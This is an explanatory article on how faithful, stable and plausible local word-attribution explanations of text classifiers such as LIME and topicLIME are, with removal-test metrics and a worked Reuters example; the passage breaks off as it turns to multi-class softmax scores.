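# How good are local explanations of multi-class text classifiers, and does human correction improve them?

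## What is a local explanation of a text classifier, and what can be good or bad about it?

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, or classes. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and accounting firms use them to sort incoming invoices. A developer trains the program on documents that people have labelled, and it then picks a class for unlabelled documents. A multi-class text classifier picks exactly one class out of three or more for each document.

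A local explanation is an account of why a classifier gave a particular document its class. It is usually a short list of words from the document, each with a weight, or attribution, that shows how much the word counted for or against the class. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers these word lists alongside free-prose explanations and the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. Research has moved towards those newer forms, but word lists are easier to test because an experimenter can delete any listed word and run the classifier again.

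Researchers have asked how to tell a good list from a bad one, and whether these lists get better when a person corrects them while the classifier is still in training. Both questions depend on what "good" means, which is hard to settle without knowing where the weights come from.

### From words to class probabilities

Kiefer (2023), in *Human-centered Interactions with Text Classifiers*, used Reuters R52, a collection of 9,100 news-agency reports in 52 classes, with 6,532 for training and 2,568 for testing. Document 9 reports that a consortium led by Whim Creek Consolidated is buying the company Forrest Gold from CRA. It gives some of the partners' shares in the consortium and ends by mentioning Forrest Gold's two mines in Western Australia and an undeveloped gold project. The classifier chose the class "gold" instead of the correct class, "acquisition".

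Kiefer's default classifier is logistic regression, one of the simplest in use. It needs the document as a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A common choice is TF-IDF, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by a measure of how rare the word is across the collection, so that "the" gets little weight and "ounces" gets more. Training then gives each word a coefficient. For a single class, with word values x₁ to xₙ, coefficients a₁ to aₙ and a constant b, the probability is:

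p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b))

A large positive sum brings p close to 1, and a large negative sum brings it close to 0. A common way to extend this to 52 classes is to compute one such value per class, scale the values so that they add up to 1, and pick the class with the highest value.

For document 9, the classifier outputs only 52 probabilities, with "gold" the highest. These don't show whether the mention of mines, the company's name or the agency's formatting led to that prediction. If the classifier is a logistic regression, an expert can look up its coefficients, though there may be 52 for every word in the vocabulary. A neural network has no such table. A post-hoc explanation addresses this with a separate procedure that runs after training and doesn't change the classifier.

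### How LIME finds the weights

Kiefer explained document 9 with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME has to run the classifier many times, but it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. A classifier may behave in a very complicated way over all possible documents and still behave simply enough, on documents much like this one, for a linear model to approximate it. LIME fits such a linear model, called the surrogate model, and uses its weights as the explanation.

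LIME begins by making altered copies of the document, called perturbations. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software makes them. For a document with d distinct words, the program picks a number from 1 to d uniformly at random and deletes that many distinct words, also chosen at random. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so a copy of document 9 that loses "gold" loses all five occurrences, including the three in the company's name. By default the program makes 5,000 copies. It runs the classifier on each one and records the probability of the class being explained, in this case "gold".

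LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original, because copies missing a few words are more informative about how the classifier behaves near the document than copies missing nearly all of them. In the software, this weight depends only on the share of distinct words that is missing. Under the default setting, it is 0.98 for a copy missing a tenth of its words, 0.50 for one missing half, and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths. Every number of deletions is equally likely, so the average copy lacks about half the words and the "local" neighbourhood is fairly wide.

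LIME then looks for the simple model that best matches the recorded probabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues write the search as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the document, and ξ(x) is its explanation.
- f is the classifier, and f(z) is the probability it gives to the class under explanation for the altered copy z.
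- z′ is the same copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word still present.
- G is the family of candidate surrogate models, here linear ones, and g is a member of it. Its output g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the words still present, usually with a constant added.
- πₓ(z) is the closeness of the copy z to the document x.
- L is the local loss: the squared gap between classifier and surrogate, added up over all copies, with close copies counting for more.
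- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty. For text it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, which simply rules out long explanations.

Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. They then fit the weights of those words by least squares.

For document 9 and the class "gold", LIME gave the word "gold" a weight of 0.384 and the word "acquisition" a weight of −0.082. "Year" had a weight of 0.014, and the other six words on the list had weights between −0.006 and 0.005. A positive weight means that the word's presence pushes the classifier towards the class, and a negative weight means that it pushes the classifier away. In the surrogate model, deleting "gold" lowers the probability of the class by 38 percentage points, and deleting "acquisition" raises it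 by 8. Deleting both lowers it by 30, because a linear model simply adds the effects. The seven remaining words together carry less weight than "acquisition" alone. These weights apply only to the class "gold", since LIME explains each class separately.

Because the surrogate is so simple, it can be inaccurate. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the document. Kiefer objects that deleting words independently of one another produces copies that nobody would write, and that the classifier's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles real texts. Kiefer's own variant, topicLIME, deletes groups of related words together. Mardaoui and Garreau proved, however, that LIME gets simple cases right. If the classifier's output is a weighted sum of TF-IDF values, LIME's weight for a word is close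 to the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value, as it should be. Logistic regression converts that sum into a probability non-linearly, so the proof is encouraging for document 9 but doesn't cover it exactly.

### Shapley values and gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to classifiers under the name SHAP. When words are added to a text one at a time, the effect of each word on the output depends on which words are already there. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. For example, a classifier might give a two-word text a probability of 0.50, "gold" alone 0.60, "acquisition" alone 0.01 and an empty text 0.02. "Gold" adds 0.58 if it comes first and 0.49 if it comes second, so its value is 0.535. The value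 of "acquisition", calculated the same way, is −0.055. The two values sum to 0.48, the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one. LIME's weights are not guaranteed to sum to this difference. Shapley values take more computation, however, because the number of word subsets doubles with every additional word. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a regression like LIME's with a different rule for weighting the copies.

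Gradient methods use the classifier's internals, so they work only where its output varies smoothly with its input, as in neural networks. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly, and the simplest attribution multiplies the gradient by that number. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that this can fail. If a feature has already raised the output as far as it can, changing it slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the feature gets no credit for the increase. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline (for text, the numbers that represent the words can all be set to zero) and adds up the gradients along a straight line from there to the real document. The attributions then sum to the difference between the outputs for the document and the baseline.

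These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the result. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero unless both inputs rise above it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. Each has to define what it means for a word to be absent, or which altered documents count as near. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features.

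### Four things "good" can mean

If two methods give different lists for document 9, which list is better depends on the standard, and researchers use at least four. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computes. It is stable if it stays much the same when the explainer runs again, or when the document or the classifier changes slightly. It is plausible if it matches the reasons a person would give, and it has utility if it helps someone do a task, such as spotting a wrong prediction. Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate properties that each need their own tests, and stability should be tested separately too.

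Document 9 shows why faithfulness and plausibility must be judged separately. It reports a company purchase, but the classifier chose the class "gold". LIME's list gives almost all the weight to the word "gold", which is mostly part of a company's name here, and counts "acquisition" as evidence against the class. This is an implausible reason for filing a report about a company purchase, and an editor would more likely have marked "sold" and "acquisition". But the editor would be explaining a different decision from the classifier's. If the word "gold" led the classifier to its choice, LIME's list accurately describes a bad decision, and a list with "sold" and "acquisition" at the top would be plausible but unfaithful.

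Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, turn this into a rule. A test of faithfulness should use neither human opinions of the explanation nor human-provided labels, because an explainer has to work as well for wrong predictions as for right ones. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the classifier would not need one. When a list looks odd, either the classifier or the explainer may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the two. The "if" in the case of document 9 reflects this uncertainty. Removal tests, which delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again, offer a partial check.

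A correct prediction can have an odd explanation too. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word predicted the class very well in that collection but was useless elsewhere. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. The implausible explanation was valuable because it revealed a flaw that could not be seen from the test accuracy.

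A local explanation should also be stable, meaning that repeated runs give similar weights. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same document can give different weights. In document 9, the weight of −0.001 for "western" could easily change sign between runs, but the 0.384 for "gold" is unlikely to. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite this documented instability. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights settle as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises steeply with the length of the document. They also found that a setting can affect the weights as much as chance does. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction when LIME used a narrow neighbourhood and in favour of it when the neighbourhood was wider. Stability is not enough to make an explanation good, since a program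 that always highlighted the first five words of a document would be perfectly stable but explain nothing.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, just as it can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the classifier reached its output. Better decisions in a user study are therefore evidence that explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

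The distinction matters most once people start to correct explanations. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) present a method that lets a user mark irrelevant words during training, and they describe the explanation of any wrong prediction as "necessarily wrong". That is reasonable if "wrong" means implausible, but it does not follow if "wrong" means unfaithful, as document 9 shows. An editor who strikes out "gold" on the list for document 9 is objecting to the classifier's reasons, and the remedy is to change the classifier. If the next list looks better, the classifier may have learned better reasons without any change in the explainer's faithfulness.

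## Does the explanation reflect what the classifier computes?

Researchers test the faithfulness of a list such as LIME's for document 9 in two main ways. They compare the surrogate model's outputs with the classifier's, or they delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again.

### Local fidelity

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's near one document. Kiefer scores it in two ways. The mean local approximation error is the average gap between the two models on the original, unaltered documents:

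MLAE = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − gᵢ(xᵢ)|

N is the number of test documents, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's probability for document i, and gᵢ(xᵢ) is the output of the surrogate fitted to that document. If the classifier gives a document 0.90 and the surrogate gives it 0.87, the error is 0.03. The score uses only one point per document, so a surrogate can score well without explaining anything. For example, a surrogate with no word weights and a constant output of 0.90 would have zero error on this document.

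R-squared uses the altered copies instead:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

The sums run over the copies z of one document, and f̄ is the classifier's average output on them. The numerator measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the classifier's, and the denominator measures how much the classifier's output varies across copies. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting f̄. Kiefer averages R² over all test documents.

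Word lists do fairly well on fidelity compared with other formats. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared several post-hoc methods and found that explanations made of weighted features had higher fidelity than those made of rules.

### topicLIME

Kiefer's topicLIME deletes whole groups of related words, on the theory that the resulting copies are more like real documents and that a surrogate fitted to them will be more accurate.

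The groups come from a topic model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation. It treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of word probabilities, and it infers both without using labels. The user must choose the number of topics. Kiefer chose it with a coherence score, which measures how similar the contexts of a topic's main words are and agrees well with human ratings of topics. This gave 19 topics for Reuters R52 and 13 for AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes. The main words of one AG News topic are "court", "company", "charge", "million", "trial" and "drug".

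topicLIME first groups the document's words by topic, assigning each word to the topic in which it is most probable. Words that the topic model doesn't know go into a leftover group. topicLIME then makes altered copies of the document by deleting all the words in randomly chosen groups. The rest works like LIME, except that the linear model has one weight per group.

For document 9 and the class "gold", topicLIME gave a weight of 0.383 to the group "gold", "consortium", "unit", "disclose", "mining", "mines" and "project", and −0.086 to "sold" and "acquisition". LIME gave "gold" alone 0.384, so the other six words seem to contribute almost nothing, which topicLIME's output doesn't show. In other documents, the weight is spread more evenly within a group. Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, show a short notice about lending rates in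 which topicLIME gives 0.288 to the group "discount", "rates" and "rate". LIME's separate weights for those words add up to 0.305.

Kiefer compared the two methods on Reuters, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts in 20 classes. The classifiers were logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Collection | Classifier | Error, LIME | Error, topicLIME | R², LIME | R², topicLIME |
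|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters R52 | XGBoost | 0.0195 | 0.0076 | 0.864 | 0.951 |
| Reuters R52 | Logistic regression | 0.0545 | 0.0409 | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Reuters R52 | SVM | 0.0371 | 0.0277 | 0.733 | 0.862 |
| 20 Newsgroups | XGBoost | 0.0071 | 0.0032 | 0.755 | 0.798 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Logistic regression | 0.0321 | 0.0169 | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| 20 Newsgroups | SVM | 0.0240 | 0.0156 | 0.733 | 0.765 |
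| AG News | XGBoost | 0.0394 | 0.0342 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| AG News | Logistic regression | 0.0736 | 0.0678 | 0.732 | 0.761 |
| AG News | SVM | 0.0634 | 0.0602 | 0.785 | 0.808 |

topicLIME did better in all nine comparisons, but by very different amounts. With XGBoost, the error fell by 61% on Reuters and by 13% on AG News. The absolute differences are small too: on Reuters with XGBoost, LIME's surrogate was off by about two percentage points and topicLIME's by just under one.

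The two scores can also conflict. With XGBoost, LIME had a lower error on 20 Newsgroups than on Reuters, which suggests a better fit, but also a lower R², which suggests a worse one. This is probably because deleting words changes the classifier's output less on 20 Newsgroups. When the output varies little, a poor surrogate can have a low error even though it misses most of the variation.

### Is the comparison fair?

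Kiefer calculated each method's R² on that method's own copies, and some copies are easier to fit than others. Suppose a classifier gives a text a probability of 0.90 if it contains at least one of the words "gold" and "bullion", and 0.10 otherwise. LIME deletes the two words independently, so there are four kinds of copy, with outputs of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10. If all four count equally, the best linear model has a constant of 0.30 and a weight of 0.40 for each word. It gives the full text 1.10, an error of 0.20, and its R² is 0.67. If the topic model has put both words in one group, topicLIME always deletes them together. That leaves two kinds of copy, with outputs of 0.90 and 0.10, which a linear model fits with no error and an R² of 1. But this R² doesn't measure the fit on texts with only one of the words, because topicLIME never ran the classifier on any.

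The same thing happens on a larger scale in real documents. A text with 60 distinct words has 2⁶⁰ possible copies if the program can delete each word separately, but only 64 if it deletes the words in six whole groups.

The difference in the number of features could favor either method. topicLIME's explanations had five groups of words, and Kiefer let LIME use as many words as those groups contained. LIME's surrogate therefore had more weights to adjust, which should have helped it. But LIME deletes words from the whole document, and its surrogate can't account for the effects of words that aren't on its list. topicLIME's five groups may cover most of a short document, which would leave less unexplained.

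Kiefer also ran a control, LIME-SFA, which deletes whole groups but gives each word its own weight. With XGBoost on Reuters it had an error of 0.0053 and an R² of 0.952, slightly better than topicLIME on both. The improvement over LIME therefore comes from how the copies are made, not from reporting groups instead of words. Kiefer takes this as support for the idea that more realistic copies give better surrogates, but it is equally consistent with group deletion being easier to fit, as with "gold" and "bullion". Words in the same group are always present or absent together, so the copies contain no evidence about how LIME-SFA should divide the weight between them.

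The approximation error is a fairer basis for comparison than R² because it is measured on the same unaltered documents for both methods. topicLIME has the lower error, so its surrogates probably match the classifier better on the document itself. An experimenter would have to score both methods' surrogates on the same altered copies to show that topicLIME's also match the classifier better around the document.

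### Deleting the highlighted words

LIME's surrogate for document 9 predicts that removing the word "gold" would lower the class probability by 38 percentage points. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this by deleting the word. Removal tests do this systematically, and they work for any method that ranks words, whether or not it uses a surrogate.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard scores for text in 2020. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them in a common notation, which comes down to this:

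comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s is the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted, x is the full text, and R is the set of highlighted words. Suppose the classifier gives the full text 0.90, the text without its top two words 0.35, and those two words alone 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because the highlighted words alone were then nearly enough to produce the original probability.

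Neither number means much without a comparison. If deleting two random words also lowered the probability to 0.35, the words chosen by the explanation would matter no more to the classifier than random ones.

The scores also depend on how many words the experimenter deletes. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids choosing a number. The experimenter deletes the words one after another, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and averages the drop over all the steps:

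AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words)], for i = 1 to N

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows a problem with this average using classifiers so simple that the right explanation is known. In one linear model, four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1.0. Deleting them in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. In another model, the contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and the second scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one feature.

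Interactions between features shift the scores too. Edin and colleagues built one model in which either of two features is enough for an effect, and another in which both are necessary. With the best possible order of deletion, the first model reached 0.60 and the second 0.925. The same thing happened with real language models. On one dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. The remedy is to rescale:

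normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, about 479 million for 12 words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step.

Raw AOPC can mislead when used to judge whether human correction improves explanations, because correction effectively produces a different model. If corrections teach the classifier to rely on fewer words, its raw AOPC can rise even though the explainer's faithfulness hasn't changed. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw scores across models, several of them to claim that a training method makes models more interpretable.

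### Combined Removal Impact

Kiefer's own removal score, Combined Removal Impact, deletes the top k% of an explanation's features in one go and averages the drop over the test documents:

CRI = (1/N) Σ [p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ)]

The predicted class is ŷ, and x̃ᵢ is document i without those features. With XGBoost as the classifier, topicLIME scored higher than LIME on all three datasets: 0.302 versus 0.271 on Reuters, 0.112 versus 0.097 on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.277 versus 0.229 on AG News. Kiefer concludes that topicLIME's explanations are more faithful to the classifier than LIME's.

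A feature is a single word in LIME but a group of words in topicLIME. For document 9, both explanations contain nine words, but the top half of LIME's list is four or five words, while the top half of topicLIME's is one of its two groups, which has seven. Deleting more text usually lowers the probability more, whichever words it contains, so part of topicLIME's advantage may come from larger deletions. A test that deleted the same number of words for both methods would show how much.

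On 20 Newsgroups, deleting the top features lowered the probability by only about a third as much as on Reuters, which supports the earlier guess about the fidelity scores.

### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that a text with its key words missing is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the deleted words may have been important, or the classifier may behave erratically on incomplete text. The problem is worse for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, because a text of two isolated words is less like a normal document than a document missing two words. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for large language models, warns that even minor changes to a text can cause this problem.

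Comparing with random deletions helps, since those also damage the text, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because deleting a noun can damage a sentence much more than deleting "the".

The objection is weaker for a classifier that ignores word order, such as a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, because deleting a word mostly removes one term from a sum. It is much stronger for neural networks that read a text as a sequence. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that developers usually train masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, with 12% or 15% of the words hidden. A removal test may hide anything from 0% to 100%.

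Tests that delete words may favor LIME over gradient-based methods. LIME finds its weights by deleting words, so these tests are close to the task LIME is fitted to.

#### Retraining

One reply, proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, is to retrain the classifier on data with the gaps. The experimenter deletes the supposedly important features from all the data, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether it performs worse than a model trained with random features deleted. The new model is therefore tested on inputs with the same kind of gaps as its training data.

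*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), an earlier paper by Madsen and others, adapted the procedure to text and made it recursive. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful". If an explainer correctly names "dreadful" and the experimenter masks it, the new model can learn from "awful" and perform as well as before, which makes the explainer look wrong. In the recursive version, the experimenter computes a new explanation after each round of masking, and so masks "awful" next. If performance stays below that of random masking, the explanations are faithful.

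Madsen and colleagues later listed three faults in this approach. It requires training many models, which is impractical for slow explanation methods such as exact Shapley values. It also leaks the correct answers, because which words are masked depends on the class, and the pattern of gaps can reveal the class. Most seriously, it tests a retrained model, whose behaviour does not establish with certainty whether an explanation is true of the classifier already in use.

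#### Training on masked text

The 2023 alternative, from Madsen and colleagues, is to train the classifier to handle masked words from the start. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and mask that share of its words. The trained classifier can handle any pattern of masked words, so removal tests need no retraining.

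They also check that this has worked, which earlier studies had not done. They record the network's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then use a statistical test to see whether the values differ on texts masked according to an explanation. The test can detect a problem but can't prove that there is none. They then mask the top 10% of words, recompute the explanation, mask another 10%, and continue until all the words are masked. At each step, they compare the classifier's performance with its performance under random masking.

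They applied this to RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on 16 classification datasets with nine ways of ranking words. Methods that mask words to find the important ones were generally more faithful than gradient-based methods. These methods may really be better once the classifier can handle masked words, although the head start mentioned above could also contribute to the result.

This is the most convincing reply to the objection, but it works only if the developer has trained the classifier this way. For most existing classifiers, including the ones in Kiefer's comparison, an experimenter still has to use ordinary deletions.

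Normalised AOPC makes scores comparable between models, but it doesn't help with this problem because it still computes them from texts with missing words. The deletion order that sets the upper limit may also be the one that produces the texts the model handles least reliably.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler removal test that keeps or drops each word at random, with probabilities based on its attribution (scaled to lie between 0 and 1). The chance of keeping a word equals its attribution when testing sufficiency, and one minus its attribution when testing comprehensiveness. A word with an attribution of 0.8 is therefore kept 80% of the time in the first test and 20% of the time in the second. Dropping a word means setting the numbers that represent it inside the model to zero. Both scores measure how far the model's output moves, relative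 to an input of all zeros, and higher is better.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that this way of measuring sufficiency rewards methods for assigning high attributions. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. The random attributions got a higher sufficiency score (0.132, compared with less than 0.09 for the gradient methods) because the model received about four times as much text.

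Huang and Chan's correction is to make every method keep the same expected share of words, π. They raise each attribution sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For example, two words with attributions of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average of 0.45. To reach a target of 0.60, α has to be 0.5, which turns the attributions into 0.90 and 0.30. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

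Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on two language models with seven and eight billion parameters, using three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. However, their average comprehensiveness was higher than that of three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, random attributions had the highest comprehensiveness on one model and the second highest on the other. Huang and Chan's own attribution method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but they had also designed the score.

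Most methods beat random attributions only when the target was above 0.5, so that more than half the words counted as important. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words badly. Either way, this is a problem for short explanations, because a list of five or ten words is a small share of most documents, and these methods struggled to beat chance at small shares. The results come from general-purpose language models and may not carry over to a classifier trained for one task. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that zeroing out words still produces inputs that don't occur naturally, so the correction makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't answer the main objection.

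### Classifiers with nothing to learn

In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025), Kamp, Bakker and Blok tested whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness can detect a bad explainer. They needed a case where they knew what a good explainer would do, so they made datasets with no pattern. In one, each text was a random sequence of punctuation marks, with no mark repeated, and had a random class label. They trained the language models BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 8,000 of these texts. As expected, neither did better than chance.

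Position is unrelated to class in these texts, so over many texts the top-ranked mark should turn up equally often at every position. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each explainer departed from this, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. On the punctuation texts with BERT, the plain gradient method scored 0.44, and the other five, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, scored between 0.23 and 0.31. On another dataset, made of full stops and commas, the plain gradient method scored 0.66 with ModernBERT, while LIME scored 0.07. The gradient method gave the top rank disproportionately often to marks near the beginning of the text, which can't have come from any pattern in the data.

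This did not show up in the removal scores. On the punctuation texts, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every explainer on both models, and the plain gradient method scored 0.00 on both. The models' outputs barely changed whatever the experimenters deleted, so a sufficiency of zero, normally a perfect score, is not evidence of a good explanation here.

A classifier that has learned nothing doesn't rely on particular words, so this result doesn't show that removal tests fail on classifiers that work. Kamp and colleagues suggest using near-zero scores as a warning about the classifier itself. They expect the scores to be partly reliable when a classifier has learned a task only partly, but leave that case for later research. Classifiers are usually at this stage when a person corrects explanations during training, because they start with very few labelled documents.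 A rise in removal scores over the first rounds may therefore show only that the classifier has begun to learn.

Kamp and colleagues found that, in all six combinations of dataset and model, the explainer that disagreed most with the others about positions also had the strongest position bias. Comparing several explainers could therefore be a simple alternative way to spot one that may be biased, although the majority can be wrong too.

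### Do the scores agree with each other?

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often disagree about which explanation is better, and not always because one of the measures is flawed. Suppose a classifier gives a text containing the words "gold", "bullion" and "price" a score of 0.90 for the class "gold". One explainer highlights "gold" and another highlights "price". Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the highlighted word is kept, so lower is better. "Gold" alone gets 0.50 and "price" alone gets 0.20, so sufficiency is 0.40 for the first explanation and 0.70 for the second, which favors the first. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted word is removed, so higher is better. The text gets 0.80 without "gold" and 0.55 without "price", so comprehensiveness is 0.10 for the first explanation and 0.35 for the second, which favors the second. Both results are correct, because "gold"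 is the best single clue in this text, but removing it lowers the score only slightly when "bullion" is still there to provide almost the same evidence.

Shanklin and colleagues proved in November 2026 that such reversals can occur between any two of three common scores. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they looked at infidelity, which asks whether the attributions correctly predict how much the output changes when the input changes. For a set of random changes I to the input, it is the average of:

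(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where φ·I is the change that the attributions φ predict and the bracket is the change that really happens. This is close to what LIME minimises when it fits its surrogate. A method can therefore look good on infidelity, for much the same reason that it has good local fidelity, and look bad when an experimenter deletes its top words.

Reversals happen in practice too. Kamp and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Heyen and colleagues in which LIME's explanations became more faithful as the language model grew, except when measured by comprehensiveness. Sarpong and Commey report that studies using the same benchmarks have disagreed about which attribution method is most faithful.

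Shanklin and colleagues disagree with researchers who have concluded from this that the scores are too unreliable to use. They argue that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete requirement, and that every score depends on further choices about which altered inputs to look at, what counts as a good result, and how to combine the results. They think these choices should depend on what the explanation is for. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when refusing credit, and find that the purpose of the notice settles some of these choices but not others.

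Comprehensiveness seems the more relevant of the two removal scores for people who correct explanations, because someone who wants to strike out "gold" needs to know whether the prediction depends on it. But as the example above shows, "gold" would get a low comprehensiveness score in a text that also contains "bullion", and the classifier could still misuse the word in the next document.

### Do they agree with known answers?

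A better way to judge a score or an explainer is to test it on a classifier whose reasons are already known, as Edin and colleagues did with linear models and Kamp and colleagues did with random labels. This is much harder in realistic tasks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tested image classifiers and found that existing removal scores often couldn't distinguish serious attribution methods from randomly generated maps. It proposes a new score, whose rankings matched people's preferences better in a user study. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, that result is evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't show whether the new score measures faithfulness.

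Another way to test explainers is to add artificial clues to a dataset, so that a model learns to rely on them, and then check whether the explainers find the clues. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Bastings and colleagues did this with real datasets. The results depended on both the model and the task, and no explainer could be recommended for all cases. Retraining experiments led to the same conclusion.

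*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ by one edit, such as an added sentiment word. The features inside the model that respond to the edit count as the correct answer, and an explainer is scored on whether it ranks them above features that don't. The experimenters first check that the model's output moves in the expected direction after the edit, a check that the models in Kamp and colleagues' experiment would have failed. If the output doesn't respond to a sentiment word inserted on purpose, no test based on that output can show whether an explanation is faithful.

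An explainer that reliably finds a word planted by an experimenter may still do badly on a prediction that rests on many weak clues. A planted clue is usually a single, conspicuous word, and the classifier is likely to rely on it heavily. In document 9, by contrast, the evidence for "acquisition" is spread over "sold", "acquisition", "consortium" and several share percentages.

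## What changes when there are more than two classes?

For an email filter that chooses between "spam" and "not spam", one list of words is enough to explain both answers. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a word that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. If LIME gives "invoice" a weight of −0.20 for "spam", its weight for "not spam" is +0.20 when calculated from the same altered copies of the email.

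This fails with three or more classes. A word that counts against "gold" in document 9 may be evidence for "acquisition" or any of the other 50 classes, and a word that counts for "gold" may also count for "acquisition". Readers therefore need to know which class an explanation is about and which alternative that class is being compared with.

### A word that supports two classes

Suppose a classifier has the classes "gold", "acquisition" and "other". It gives each class a score s and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

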